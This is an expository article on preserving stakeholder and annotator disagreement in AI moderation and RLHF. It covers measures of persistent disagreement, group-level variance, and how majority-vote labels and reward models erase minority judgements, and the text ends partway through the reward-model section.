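# Keeping Systematic Stakeholder Disagreement in AI Decision Systems Without Paralysis

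## What it means to keep disagreement in an AI decision

Many AI systems make or prepare decisions that the people affected disagree about. Suppose a social media platform uses an AI system to decide whether to keep or remove comments that joke about a religious minority. The platform asks 100 stakeholders, meaning people who are affected by the decision or have a claim to a say in it. Seventy want to keep the comments and 30 want to remove them, and most of the 30 belong to that minority. If the platform follows the majority, the system keeps the comments and behaves exactly as it would have if all 100 had wanted to keep them.

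Two different populations could produce that count. In the first, all 100 people think the comments should stay, but each answers wrongly 30% of the time through haste, fatigue or a misread instruction. A majority of five such people is wrong about one time in six, while a majority of 101 almost never is, because independent errors cancel out. In the second, 70 people would always answer "keep" and 30 would always answer "remove". Raising the sample from 100 to 10,000 narrows the margin of error around the 30% from about nine percentage points to about one, but it does not shrink the 30% or help the platform resolve the split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one round of anonymous forced votes cannot distinguish these populations. The next section describes tests that can.

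Real splits are rarely so clean. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed the removal judgements of 16,221 US respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. On identical comments, the probability of asking for removal was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 0.31 for others, and 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. These gaps are far narrower than the one in the invented case, but they matter once a platform turns judgements into removals. To simulate that step, Chen and Lee drew teams of 20 moderators, let one randomly chosen member decide each comment, and measured how much the toxicity perceived by each group fell. When non-LGB moderators dominated the pool, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for other users. LGB users caught up only when LGB moderators made up roughly 40% of the pool, or roughly 70% when a majority of five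 decided (a figure that rests partly on estimated votes, since respondents had not all rated the same comments). Groups with averages as close as 0.33 and 0.31 can presumably still disagree a good deal about *which* comments should go.

### From many judgements to one ruling

A platform cannot put every comment to 100 people, so it consults some people in advance and trains a model on their answers. These people are called annotators. Developers use their labels ("toxic", "not toxic") or their comparisons of two outputs to train or test a model. An annotator may not be a stakeholder. For example, a crowd worker may label jokes about a group that neither he nor anyone he knows belongs to. Developers combine the labels using an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual judgements into one collective result. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll,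 2025) describes a "majority wins" rule, under which developers treat the most common label as the truth and discard the rest.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often go through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and use its scores to train the language model. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the standard pipeline fits a single reward model to everyone's pooled judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this assumes aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. That assumption is reasonable when the disagreement comes from slips of attention. But if 30 annotators out of 100 sincerely disagree with the other 70, there is no hidden common answer to recover, and the developer's choice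 of aggregation rule also determines whose view prevails.

Every such system also has a default, which is the outcome that holds when no decision is reached. In the comment case, the comments stay up until the platform removes them.

### Three places where disagreement can survive

The platform can keep the disagreement in its data and model by storing each annotator's label and having the model predict how people would divide over a new comment. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes two such designs. The first is a model whose outputs vary in the same proportions as the population's opinions. The second is a steerable model, which takes a set of preferences as an extra input and answers accordingly. Applied literally to moderation, the first design would remove three in ten identical comments at random, which neither the 70 nor the 30 asked for. Even with an accurate model of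 the disagreement, the platform still has to decide whether to remove the comment.

The platform can also accommodate the minority in the ruling itself. It might keep the comments but place them behind a warning, take them down only in forums where the targeted group gathers, or give that group's judgements more weight on this type of comment.

Whatever the platform decides, it can also publish a record of the count, the dissenters' reasons and the conditions for reopening the question.

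A system may do any one of these without the others. A model can predict the 70/30 split accurately, but if the system removes a comment only when more than half object, the minority view never changes an outcome. A panel might instead give the 30 percent a decisive voice but publish only the word "removed". A developer's claim that its system "preserves disagreement" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the disagreement is kept in the model, the decision or the published explanation.

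### Counting paralysis

The obvious worry about keeping disagreement is paralysis, which here means failing to decide in time, so that the default takes effect without anyone having chosen it. It shows up in the share of cases still undecided at the deadline, the delay between opening a case and ruling on it, and how often the default takes effect.

Wikipedia editors can open a "request for comment" on a dispute, and another editor is then supposed to close the discussion with a verdict. Researchers followed 7,316 of these discussions from 2011 to 2017. Nearly 58% were formally closed, and almost 80% of the rest, or about a third of the total, went stale, as Vice reported in *a third of wikipedia discussions are stuck in forever beefs*. Disagreement may not be the only cause. Amy X. Zhang, a co-author of the study, told MIT CSAIL in *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* that editors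 may be waiting for someone to close the discussion, so part of the problem may be a shortage of people willing to give a verdict.

Delay is harder to interpret because a system could lower its average by deciding only the easy cases, so the average means little without the share of cases left undecided. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to posts, and the public sees a note only after raters who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. Without that agreement, the note keeps the status "Needs More Ratings". *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average publication delay of more than 24 hours. That average covers only the small fraction of notes that are published, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share rated helpful has broadly declined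 since May 2024.

The number of times the default wins can overstate paralysis, because people sometimes choose the default. If 600 of 1,000 disputed comments get a ruling (420 to keep, 180 to remove) and 400 lapse, 820 comments stay online, but 420 of those were kept by a decision. Only the 400 lapses are paralysis, and lapses have causes other than disagreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled tweets from one day in September 2022 under Twitter's own hate speech policy. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, which the researchers attribute to how the company allocated its resources. To find out whether disagreement causes paralysis, a platform would have to log why each case lapsed.

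A default also favours one side. Suppose the platform requires 80 of the 100 stakeholders to agree before it changes anything. Neither the 70 who want disputed comments shown nor the 30 who want them removed can reach that threshold, so the comments stay up or stay hidden according to the default. Whoever set the default has therefore decided the outcome. On Community Notes, the default is to show no note, which suits the author of the disputed post.

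### Reasons for keeping disagreement

The 30 may know something that the 70 do not. A phrase that outsiders take for a clumsy joke may be a familiar threat to the people who receive it. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) build on this idea to argue for disagreement on grounds of knowledge rather than rights. They warn of "perspectival homogenization", which occurs when a step in making an AI system unjustifiably shuts out or weakens relevant disagreement.

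They draw on four bodies of research:

- Studies of diverse groups suggest that people from different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task and make fewer of the same mistakes. They also share information more thoroughly, because they do not assume that everyone already has it.
- Standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, holds that people who have collectively examined and resisted a form of oppression can often recognise it where others miss it.
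- Research on argument finds that open disagreement pushes people to produce reasons and look for evidence. Groups that disagree do better on logic problems such as the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule.
- Disagreement is evidence about reliability. If well-placed judges divide over a type of comment, a developer should have less confidence in a classifier trained on their labels.

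Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the argument beyond matters of taste. Medical experts disagree over clinical data in informative ways, and a lone evaluator may spot a privacy risk because she knows of a dataset that her colleagues don't. A majority vote would treat her judgment as an outlier. They acknowledge that social differences may have little bearing on the skills people bring to routine tasks.

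The argument supports some ways of keeping disagreement better than others. A database of 30 dissenting labels preserves the warning about reliability, but much of the promised benefit comes from people giving reasons and responding to them, which labelling doesn't require. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore criticise methods that collect judgements from isolated individuals, however diverse. Their work is a philosophical synthesis and does not test AI systems. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) provides experimental evidence that also supports keeping disagreement. It used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 participants to fine-tune language models, and preserving disagreement improved toxicity reduction by 53% relative to majority voting. Toxicity is only one measure among several, though, and the result does not show whether the dissenters would see their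 views reflected in the model.

Fairness would be a reason to keep the disagreement even if the 30 had no special knowledge. When errors are random, everyone is outvoted now and then, but when the split is stable, the same 30 people lose on every comment, so 30% of the votes gets them none of the rulings. Hendawy (2025), in *The violence of the majority*, argues that models optimised for accuracy on the largest segments of a dataset sideline minorities by design. Her opinion piece has no data of its own, but the simulations by Chen and Lee lend it some support. In every realistic moderator pool they tested, even one that matched the US population, Black users got the smallest reduction in perceived toxicity, between 10.6% and 13.5%.

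To be legitimate, a ruling must also give the people who voted against it some reason to accept it. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel for the view that the central problem is finding fair processes for deciding whose values matter. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether losers accept a ruling more readily when the process keeps their view visible.

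### Which dissent deserves weight

Some disagreement is error. Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and they place tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. If two annotators disagree about how often a name occurs in a document, at least one has miscounted. But judging whether a sentence is sexist draws on annotators' beliefs and experience, so their answers should be expected to vary. Kraus and Kroll still reject keeping every label, because annotators can be tired or confused on subjective tasks too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that annotators sometimes have no preference and choose an answer only because the form requires one.

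Malice is harder to handle than noise because filters for noise do not catch it. A troll who votes to remove everything one group posts is consistent, and Saravanan and colleagues explicitly do not treat all persistent disagreement as meaningful pluralism. A small number of people can also sway a system that waits for agreement. On Community Notes, about 20% of contributors supply about 80% of the ratings, and the most active are more politically polarised than the rest. In simulations by Nudo and colleagues, a few dozen of these highly active contributors often affected which notes appeared. They may be sincere, but a coordinated group could influence the system in the same way.

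Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that not every minority position is worth preserving. They propose collecting justifications along with judgements, so that a view based on a fallacy counts for less and a conclusion that several people reach through independent reasoning counts for more. This should work fairly well against honest mistakes. It seems weaker against people who argue skillfully in bad faith, and it risks giving too little weight to people who are right but cannot explain their reasoning in writing.

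A platform has to know why it keeps disagreement before it can decide whose disagreement should count for more. If it wants evidence, a dissenter outside the targeted group who knows the history of a slur has more to add than a member of the group who has never thought about the matter. If it wants to treat people fairly, the member should count for more, because the member has to live with the comments.

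Group membership is a poor stand-in for a view. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities whether posts containing slurs that some members have reclaimed should be reported as hate speech, and how each slur was used. Agreement within each community was low, between 0.06 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The study had only 21 completed annotation tasks, from people recruited through AI research networks, and does not claim to generalize. The targeted group is also not always the side that wants a post removed. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, compared annotators inside and outside the targeted group on 6,822 posts, built from machine-generated statements. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders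 more often called posts toxic, although for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that insiders saw.

These findings are a stronger objection to giving a group a block vote than to keeping disagreement. In the comment case, some members of the targeted group are probably among the 70, and a rule meant to include the group by counting all its members as "remove" would discard those members' judgements. It is safer to keep each judgement attached to the person who made it. Fazelpour and Fleisher similarly distinguish standpoints, which people achieve through shared reflection, from demographic labels. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organisations. This may well bring in expertise, but given the spread that Chance and colleagues found, no organisation could claim to speak for everyone.

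The last objection is that decisions have deadlines. Corrections on Community Notes lose much of their effect after attention peaks, according to research that Nudo and colleagues review. Fazelpour and Fleisher concede that productive disagreement brings friction and inefficiency. Recruiting the right people can also be slow. Chance and colleagues kept their screening survey open from October 2024 to April 2025 to obtain those 21 tasks.

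But most of the waiting comes from requiring agreement before acting, and a system can keep disagreement without that requirement. Storing separate labels or publishing a dissent doesn't delay a ruling. Fazelpour and Fleisher point to modelling techniques that leave a disagreement unresolved until decision time, when the system can apply a rule that always yields an answer. Gathering reasons is slow, but it can happen earlier. The platform in the comment case is deciding about a type of comment, so it can hold that argument before the next thousand examples arrive.

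A time limit does not prevent paralysis unless a person or a rule settles the decision once time runs out. Wikidata, a volunteer-run database and sister project to Wikipedia, sets discussion periods of 7 days for proposals to delete a property and 30 days for requests for comment. Yet *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports that when Wikidata editors fail to reach consensus, no one takes any action.

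## Telling lasting group disagreement from noise

Saravanan and colleagues prove that one round of anonymous forced votes is not enough to distinguish a firm minority of 30 people from 30 people who voted by mistake. They also work out how much uncertainty such a vote leaves and what extra data would resolve it.

### What a single vote leaves open

In their model, a person can prefer one option (+1), prefer the other (−1) or have no preference (0), perhaps because she sees a tie or refuses to choose. For the disputed comment, +1 means "keep" and −1 means "remove". Each person also has a stable tendency, the average of the answers she would give if she could consider the question afresh many times. Someone who says "keep" nine times in ten and "remove" the tenth time has a tendency of +0.8.

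Mean preference, or mu, is the average of these tendencies across the population. Persistent disagreement, or tau, is their variance, so it measures how far people differ in what they would usually say. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency, even if individual answers are erratic. Its maximum is 1, which occurs when half the population always says "keep" and the other half always says "remove". Non-binary mass, or alpha, is the expected share of answers that express no preference.

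An ordinary voting form has no button for "no preference", and the model assumes that people without one pick a side by tossing a fair coin. A 50/50 result then fits at least three populations:

| Population behind a 50/50 vote | tau | alpha | Two different people disagree | A person contradicts herself when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
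| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Unlike people without a preference, guessers pick a side even when the form lets them abstain, and they pick it at random.

The 70/30 vote is just as ambiguous. Its mean preference is 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3), which is compatible with any alpha up to 0.6 and any tau up to 0.84 minus alpha, by the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues. Tau is 0 if everyone leans the same way and the 30 votes were mistakes, and 0.84 if those votes came from people who firmly want the comment removed. Alternatively, 40 people may firmly want to keep the comment while the other 60 have no view and split evenly because the form makes them choose, in which case nobody wants it removed.

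More votes only make the estimate of mu more precise. If two populations produce the same votes, any test based on those votes alone will be wrong about one of them at least half the time. Developers are therefore relying on something other than the votes, whether they average them or keep the two sides separate.

### Asking twice and allowing abstention

To estimate tau, the analyst asks some of the same people the same question again and multiplies each person's two answers, which gives +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. If a person's two answers are independent apart from their tendency m, the product averages m². Averaging the products over everyone asked twice gives the mean squared tendency, and subtracting mu² leaves the variance of the tendencies, which is tau.

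Equivalently, tau/2 is the probability that two different people disagree minus the probability that one person disagrees with herself. The second probability is never higher than the first.

Suppose 70% of stakeholders have a tendency of +0.8 and 30% have a tendency of −0.6. The larger camp says "keep" 90% of the time and the smaller one says "remove" 80% of the time. Then:

- mu is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38, which appears as a 69% vote to keep.
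- The mean squared tendency is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.556, so tau is 0.556 − 0.38², or about 0.41.
- Two different people disagree (1 − 0.38²)/2 of the time, or about 43%.
- A person disagrees with herself (1 − 0.556)/2 of the time, or about 22%.

People contradicted each other about 21 percentage points more often than they contradicted themselves, a difference equal to half of tau. If everyone had shared a tendency of +0.38, 69% of the votes would still have been to keep, but the two rates would have been equal.

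A self-contradiction rate of 22% is realistic. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. A platform that never asks anyone the same question twice will presumably count much of this inconsistency as disagreement between people.

Repeating a question does not measure alpha, because someone who has no preference and answers at random looks exactly like someone who guesses. An abstain option does measure it, since alpha is the share of people who abstain. But an abstain option does not measure tau, so a platform that wants both numbers needs both the option and repeated questions. Even then, alpha lumps together people who see a tie, people who decline to answer and people who think the options cannot be compared.

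Saravanan and colleagues turn alpha and tau into a rule. If alpha is above some cut-off, the developer should ask for more information. If alpha is low and tau is high, the system should give different people different answers. If both are low, the developer can average out the noise. Some platforms must make one ruling for everyone, and for them a high tau means only that averaging will override somebody.

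The rule can require a lot of data. If the true values lie at least 0.1 from the cut-offs, the paper's formulas give about 15,300 repeat pairs, 61,300 single votes and 960 answers with an abstain option as enough to classify one question correctly with 95% probability. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In the researchers' simulations, 512 single votes per question and at most 64 each of the other two kinds were enough to choose the right course reliably. Nobody will collect even that much for every comment, but a platform could do it for a sample of each type, provided that the comments within a type divide people in the same way.

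All of this validation uses synthetic data that the researchers generated from the constructions in their own proofs, so the simulations confirm the algebra but don't test how real annotators behave. The assumption most likely to fail is that a person's two answers are independent once the tendency is fixed, because people remember what they said. If everyone guesses but 40% recall their first guess and repeat it, the estimate of tau comes out at 0.4, almost the same as in the worked example, although no one has a lasting view. Waiting longer between the two rounds weakens this effect, but it also gives people time to change their minds for good reasons, and the method counts such changes as noise.

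### Splitting persistent disagreement by group

Tau measures how much people differ, but not whether they differ along group lines. The law of total variance splits the variance among people into the variance between group averages and the average variance within groups. With two groups, the between-group part is the product of their population shares times the squared difference between their averages.

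If the two camps in the worked example are also two social groups, and tendencies don't vary within either group, the between-group part is 0.7 × 0.3 × 1.4², or 0.41. This accounts for all of tau, so knowing a person's group is enough to know her tendency.

The same 70% and 30% camps could also cut across the groups. In this case, the targeted religious minority makes up 30% of stakeholders, and half its members lean towards "remove" and half towards "keep". The rest of the "remove" camp comes from outside the minority. The minority's average tendency is then +0.1 and everyone else's is +0.5, so 55% of the minority's votes and 75% of other votes are for keeping the comment. Mu, tau and both disagreement rates are unchanged, but the between-group part falls to 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4², or about 0.03, which is 8% of tau.

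A platform can have strong persistent disagreement and a 20-point gap between the averages of two groups, while more than nine-tenths of that disagreement is within the groups. If the platform kept only the two averages, it would lose most of the disagreement it was trying to keep.

### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into three families. Data factors include ambiguous wording and missing context. Annotator factors include values, group identity and carelessness. Task factors include the instructions, the rating scale and the order of the items. They also distinguish causes of systematic variation, which a model could learn, from causes of random variation. Earlier taxonomies use different categories. One that Xu and Jurgens discuss separates sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Its developers tested it only on offensive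 language, where they found subjectivity to be the main cause of disagreement.

Task design can turn occasional mistakes into frequent disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes chatbot safety ratings in which each rater answers 16 or 24 detailed questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" makes the overall rating "unsafe". With 16 questions, a rater who wrongly ticked "yes" one time in a hundred would rate about 15% of harmless conversations "unsafe". In the part of the collection with 36,400 ratings, 33% were "unsafe", and some of those may well be such mistakes.

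The design of an annotation task can also create artificial agreement. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*. For tasks that draw on people's own beliefs, Kraus and Kroll therefore advise against defining every concept exhaustively. Detailed rules will raise agreement among annotators, but the labels may no longer match what anyone outside the project thinks.

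Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to estimate how much each source contributes. They start from the measurement-error model of survey research and psychology, which treats an observed answer as a true value plus an error, and they allow the true value to differ from one annotator to the next. Their model has four components:

- Instance difficulty covers properties of the item that make it hard for everybody, such as an ambiguous sentence.
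- Annotator bias is a stable habit that a person carries across items. In one of their illustrations, an annotator without medical knowledge always marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false.
- Situational noise is variation within one person, caused by tiredness or distraction.
- Relational alignment captures stable differences in how people interpret an item. One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, and both are faithful to their own standard.

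With only one question, tau cannot distinguish annotator bias from differences in interpretation. A moderator who removes everything and one who recognises a particular threat would both consistently vote to remove. Telling them apart requires the same people to answer many questions.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 items for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled the items and explained their choices. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. This is close to a real repeat test, although accepting an old explanation as sensible is easier than reaching the same answer again.

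When the researchers treated the consensus as the truth and every departure from it as an error, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30) or rounds (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but this figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotation patterns.

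The results changed when a label counted as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. Differences between items fell almost to zero (0.05), while differences between annotators became large (1.19). Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68), so they were, if anything, more sure of their own readings on the items that divided the group.

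In a final test, the researchers modelled who accepted whose labels. Differences between items should dominate if all annotators share one truth, but if each has their own, differences between labellers and between particular pairs of labeller and judge should be much larger than differences between items. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to individual truths than to a shared one, but by their own criterion the result is mixed, because items account for far more variance than labellers and pairs combined. The large variance for judges was estimated from four people and could simply mean that some people accept almost any explanation and others are picky.

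A study of health literacy seems to suggest the opposite. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026), four students scored 6,323 answers that 299 people in Ecuador and Peru gave in their own words to questions about COVID-19. Across 17,305 scores, the question accounted for 33.7% of the variance and the annotator's identity for 1.1%, leaving 65.1% unexplained. The researchers conclude that the task drives disagreement, rather than individual annotators.

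The numbers do not quite support that. They break down the variance of the scores, and scores differ mostly because respondents knew different things. If most people can name the symptoms of COVID-19 and few can explain how a mask works, differences between questions will account for a large share of the variance even when all four annotators agree perfectly. The 1.1% shows that no annotator was much more lenient than the others overall, but there could still be stable differences over particular answers, which this analysis would leave in the 65.1%. The annotators were also all undergraduates aged 19 to 22 at one university, so the study had little chance of finding disagreement between social groups.

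Some of the difference from VariErr is probably real, because scoring an answer against official health guidance leaves less room for interpretation than deciding what a sentence implies. But a variance share also depends on who took part and which variation the researchers broke down, so a platform cannot assume either figure applies to its own comments.

### How much group membership explains

The clearest group differences appear when the content concerns the group. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 252 people's DICES ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, a total of 101,286 rater-conversation pairs. In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers cheerfully. Among 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters.

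The researchers picked that example to illustrate the problem. Even here, race accounts for only about 11% of the variance in the 48 answers, because a third of the White raters sided with the Black majority and almost a third of the Black raters did not. Across the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues find that raters' characteristics matter most in combination. Race and gender together had effects that neither had alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Some of these groups are small, and the finding that Indigenous raters are especially sensitive to harmful content is based on ten people.

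Their data cleaning shows how easily filtering out noise can also remove dissent. The researchers excluded 31 raters as unreliable, and one of the warning signs was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They also looked for other suspicious behaviour, such as implausibly fast answers, and checked the response patterns by hand before excluding anyone. Filtering on disagreement alone would remove the people whose views a pluralistic system is meant to keep.

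Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, which examined DICES and two other collections of offensiveness judgements, POPQUORN and D3CODE. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 1.7% of the variation in labels for the same item in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 6.2% in D3CODE. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, compared with overall agreement of 63% to 71%. These results cover one characteristic at a time, so they don't rule out the combined effects that Homan and colleagues report.

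A second line of research tests whether demographic information helps a model predict a person's labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their baseline model learned separate weights for each annotator. They then added a component shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. On an accuracy measure where 100 is perfect, the model scored 62.2 for women without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The differences were not statistically significant for any group.

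Gender may add little to a model that has already learned how a person labels, so testing it in such a model is demanding. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested demographics on their own, training a language model on 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Adding age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions, but adding an anonymous number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding both was no better than adding the number alone. For people not in the training data, demographics gave almost no benefit.

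The researchers then found that the improvement was large for annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data and inconsistent for those who shared a common profile. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model learns how she labels and nothing about Hispanic women as a group.

In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), however, adding demographics to the text cut the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.88 to 0.79. The name-tag explanation does not fit this result well, because adding actual identifiers made the predictions worse (0.85). Adding both demographics and survey answers cut the error further, to 0.69, which suggests that what people report about themselves carries information that their demographic categories miss. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge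 the conflict and suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain it.

The subject matter probably also explains some of these null results. Both studies by Orlikowski and colleagues used fairly general content, and in the earlier one they expect group information to help more when the texts are about the groups being modelled. A joke about a religious minority is such a text, so a platform should not assume from these results that the minority sees the joke as everyone else does.

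### Why a real gap predicts individuals poorly

The crossed groups in the worked example show that a group difference can be real but of little use for predicting individual votes. The minority votes to keep the comment 55% of the time, and everyone else 75%. The best guess for any one person's vote is "keep" in both cases, so knowing the person's group doesn't change the guess. The 20-point gap explains about 4% of the variance in individual votes, which is in the range that Wang and colleagues measured.

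One vote mixes the group's tendency with personal views and momentary slips, but averaging many votes largely cancels out the personal views and slips. With 100 voters from each group, the 20-point gap is about three times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the variance that demographics cannot explain, σ², contributes σ²/n to the error in predicting an average of n people. The systematic difference between groups does not change with n.

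Their experiments fit this account. They asked language models to predict annotators' judgements of offensiveness, either from the text alone or after reasoning about how an annotator's background might affect her reaction. Balanced accuracy on individual judgements barely changed, from 0.587 without the background reasoning to 0.588 with it. But the mean squared error in estimating the share of all annotators who would find a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

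Some of that improvement may have come from prompting the models to account for any differences between people, rather than from knowledge about groups. From the text alone, the models predicted near-unanimous agreement that it was inoffensive for 37% of items, when the true figure was 17%. When the models reasoned about a particular person's background, their figure fell to 26%.

Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. When demographics predict individuals badly, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that groups do not differ. Detecting small gaps takes large samples. Chen and Lee found a two-point gap between LGB and other respondents. Reducing the margin of error to two points takes more than 4,000 independent answers from each group, so a platform with a few hundred annotators would probably miss a gap that small.

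In the comment case, the platform can use a large enough sample of the minority to estimate how its members divide, but it should not infer a member's missing vote from her religion.

### Stable views that may be mistakes

None of these tests shows that a lasting view is right. Saravanan and colleagues note that tau can reflect stable nuisance factors, such as different rubrics or different ideas of what the task is. Suppose a third of the annotators take "Should we remove this comment?" to mean "Do you dislike this comment?" They will misread it the same way next month, and their answers will look like persistent disagreement in the repeat test. If the misreading comes from a bad translation that only one language group received, the split will also follow group lines.

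Chew and colleagues give similar warnings about their own method. Two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. Specialists and novices may also form separate clusters, in which case their stable disagreement reflects unequal knowledge. A low tau also does not show that the majority is right, since a whole population can make the same mistake consistently.

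Some of these possibilities are easy to check. A platform can reword the question and see whether people still disagree, or ask them what they took it to mean. It can also check whether anyone could reasonably defend the dissenting labels. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) did this in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* for posts that annotators had labelled for sexism. They sampled 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets, and an expert classed a minority label as valid if a reason could justify it and as noise if it looked arbitrary. In one dataset, the expert classed 69% of the sampled disagreements as valid. Many of these concerned compliments based on gender, such as comparing women to delicate flowers, which some annotators took as kind and others as sexist.

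This check examines something that repetition misses, but a careless click can still produce a defensible label, and the expert may not think of the reasons behind a person's steady, well-founded view. Pandya and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, sort the labels, and it matched the manual verdicts 87% of the time. That agreement doesn't solve the problem, because the model may overlook the same reasons as the expert.

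## How training erases minority judgements, and models that keep them apart

Suppose the platform has run these checks and concluded that 70% of its stakeholders firmly want to keep a certain type of joke and 30% firmly want to remove it. It still has to train a model on their labels, and the most common method deletes the minority's labels before training begins.

### From a 70/30 split to near-certainty

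Say the platform sends each comment to three annotators chosen at random. Training then works like this:

1. Each annotator votes "keep" with probability 0.7.
2. The platform stores the majority label and discards the votes. The stored label is "keep" with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%.
3. The platform trains a classifier on the stored labels. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, gives a larger penalty the less probability the classifier assigned to the stored label. Over many similar comments, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of "keep" labels, so the classifier learns to predict "keep" with 78% confidence.
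4. The platform keeps every comment that scores above 50%, which here means all of them.

The confidence rises to 84% with five annotators per comment and approaches 100% with more, because majority voting removes a firm minority's views along with random errors. Asking more people about each comment therefore gives the platform a less accurate picture of what its stakeholders think.

A classifier trained on the individual votes would learn 70%, however many people rated each comment. With a 50% cut-off, it would give the same ruling as one trained on majorities of three. But the platform might use a different rule, for example putting a warning on any comment that at least a quarter of stakeholders want removed. The classifier trained on individual votes would trigger the warning, because it predicts 30% objections, while the one trained on majorities of three would not, because it predicts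 22%.

Majority labels are also inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people rated them. In the example above, the jokes are all alike and each annotator was consistent, but 22% of the stored labels are "remove" and 78% are "keep", so the labels look like noise.

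Even when the individual votes are kept, a model that gives one answer per comment still makes the fewest errors by siding with the largest group, as *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) explains. Some dissent also never gets recorded as a vote. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a practice of selecting annotators for speed, past accuracy and low disagreement with others. It also describes workers who give the answers they think the client wants because they could lose pay for dissenting. If the 30 do this, even a complete record of the votes will not contain their view.

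### How a reward model counts votes

Reward models, which chatbot developers fit to annotators' comparisons, typically use the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The scores still reflect the split, but the next stage can erase it. When developers train the language model on these scores, a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, it will give A 70% of the time with β = 1 and about 98.6% of the time with β = 5.

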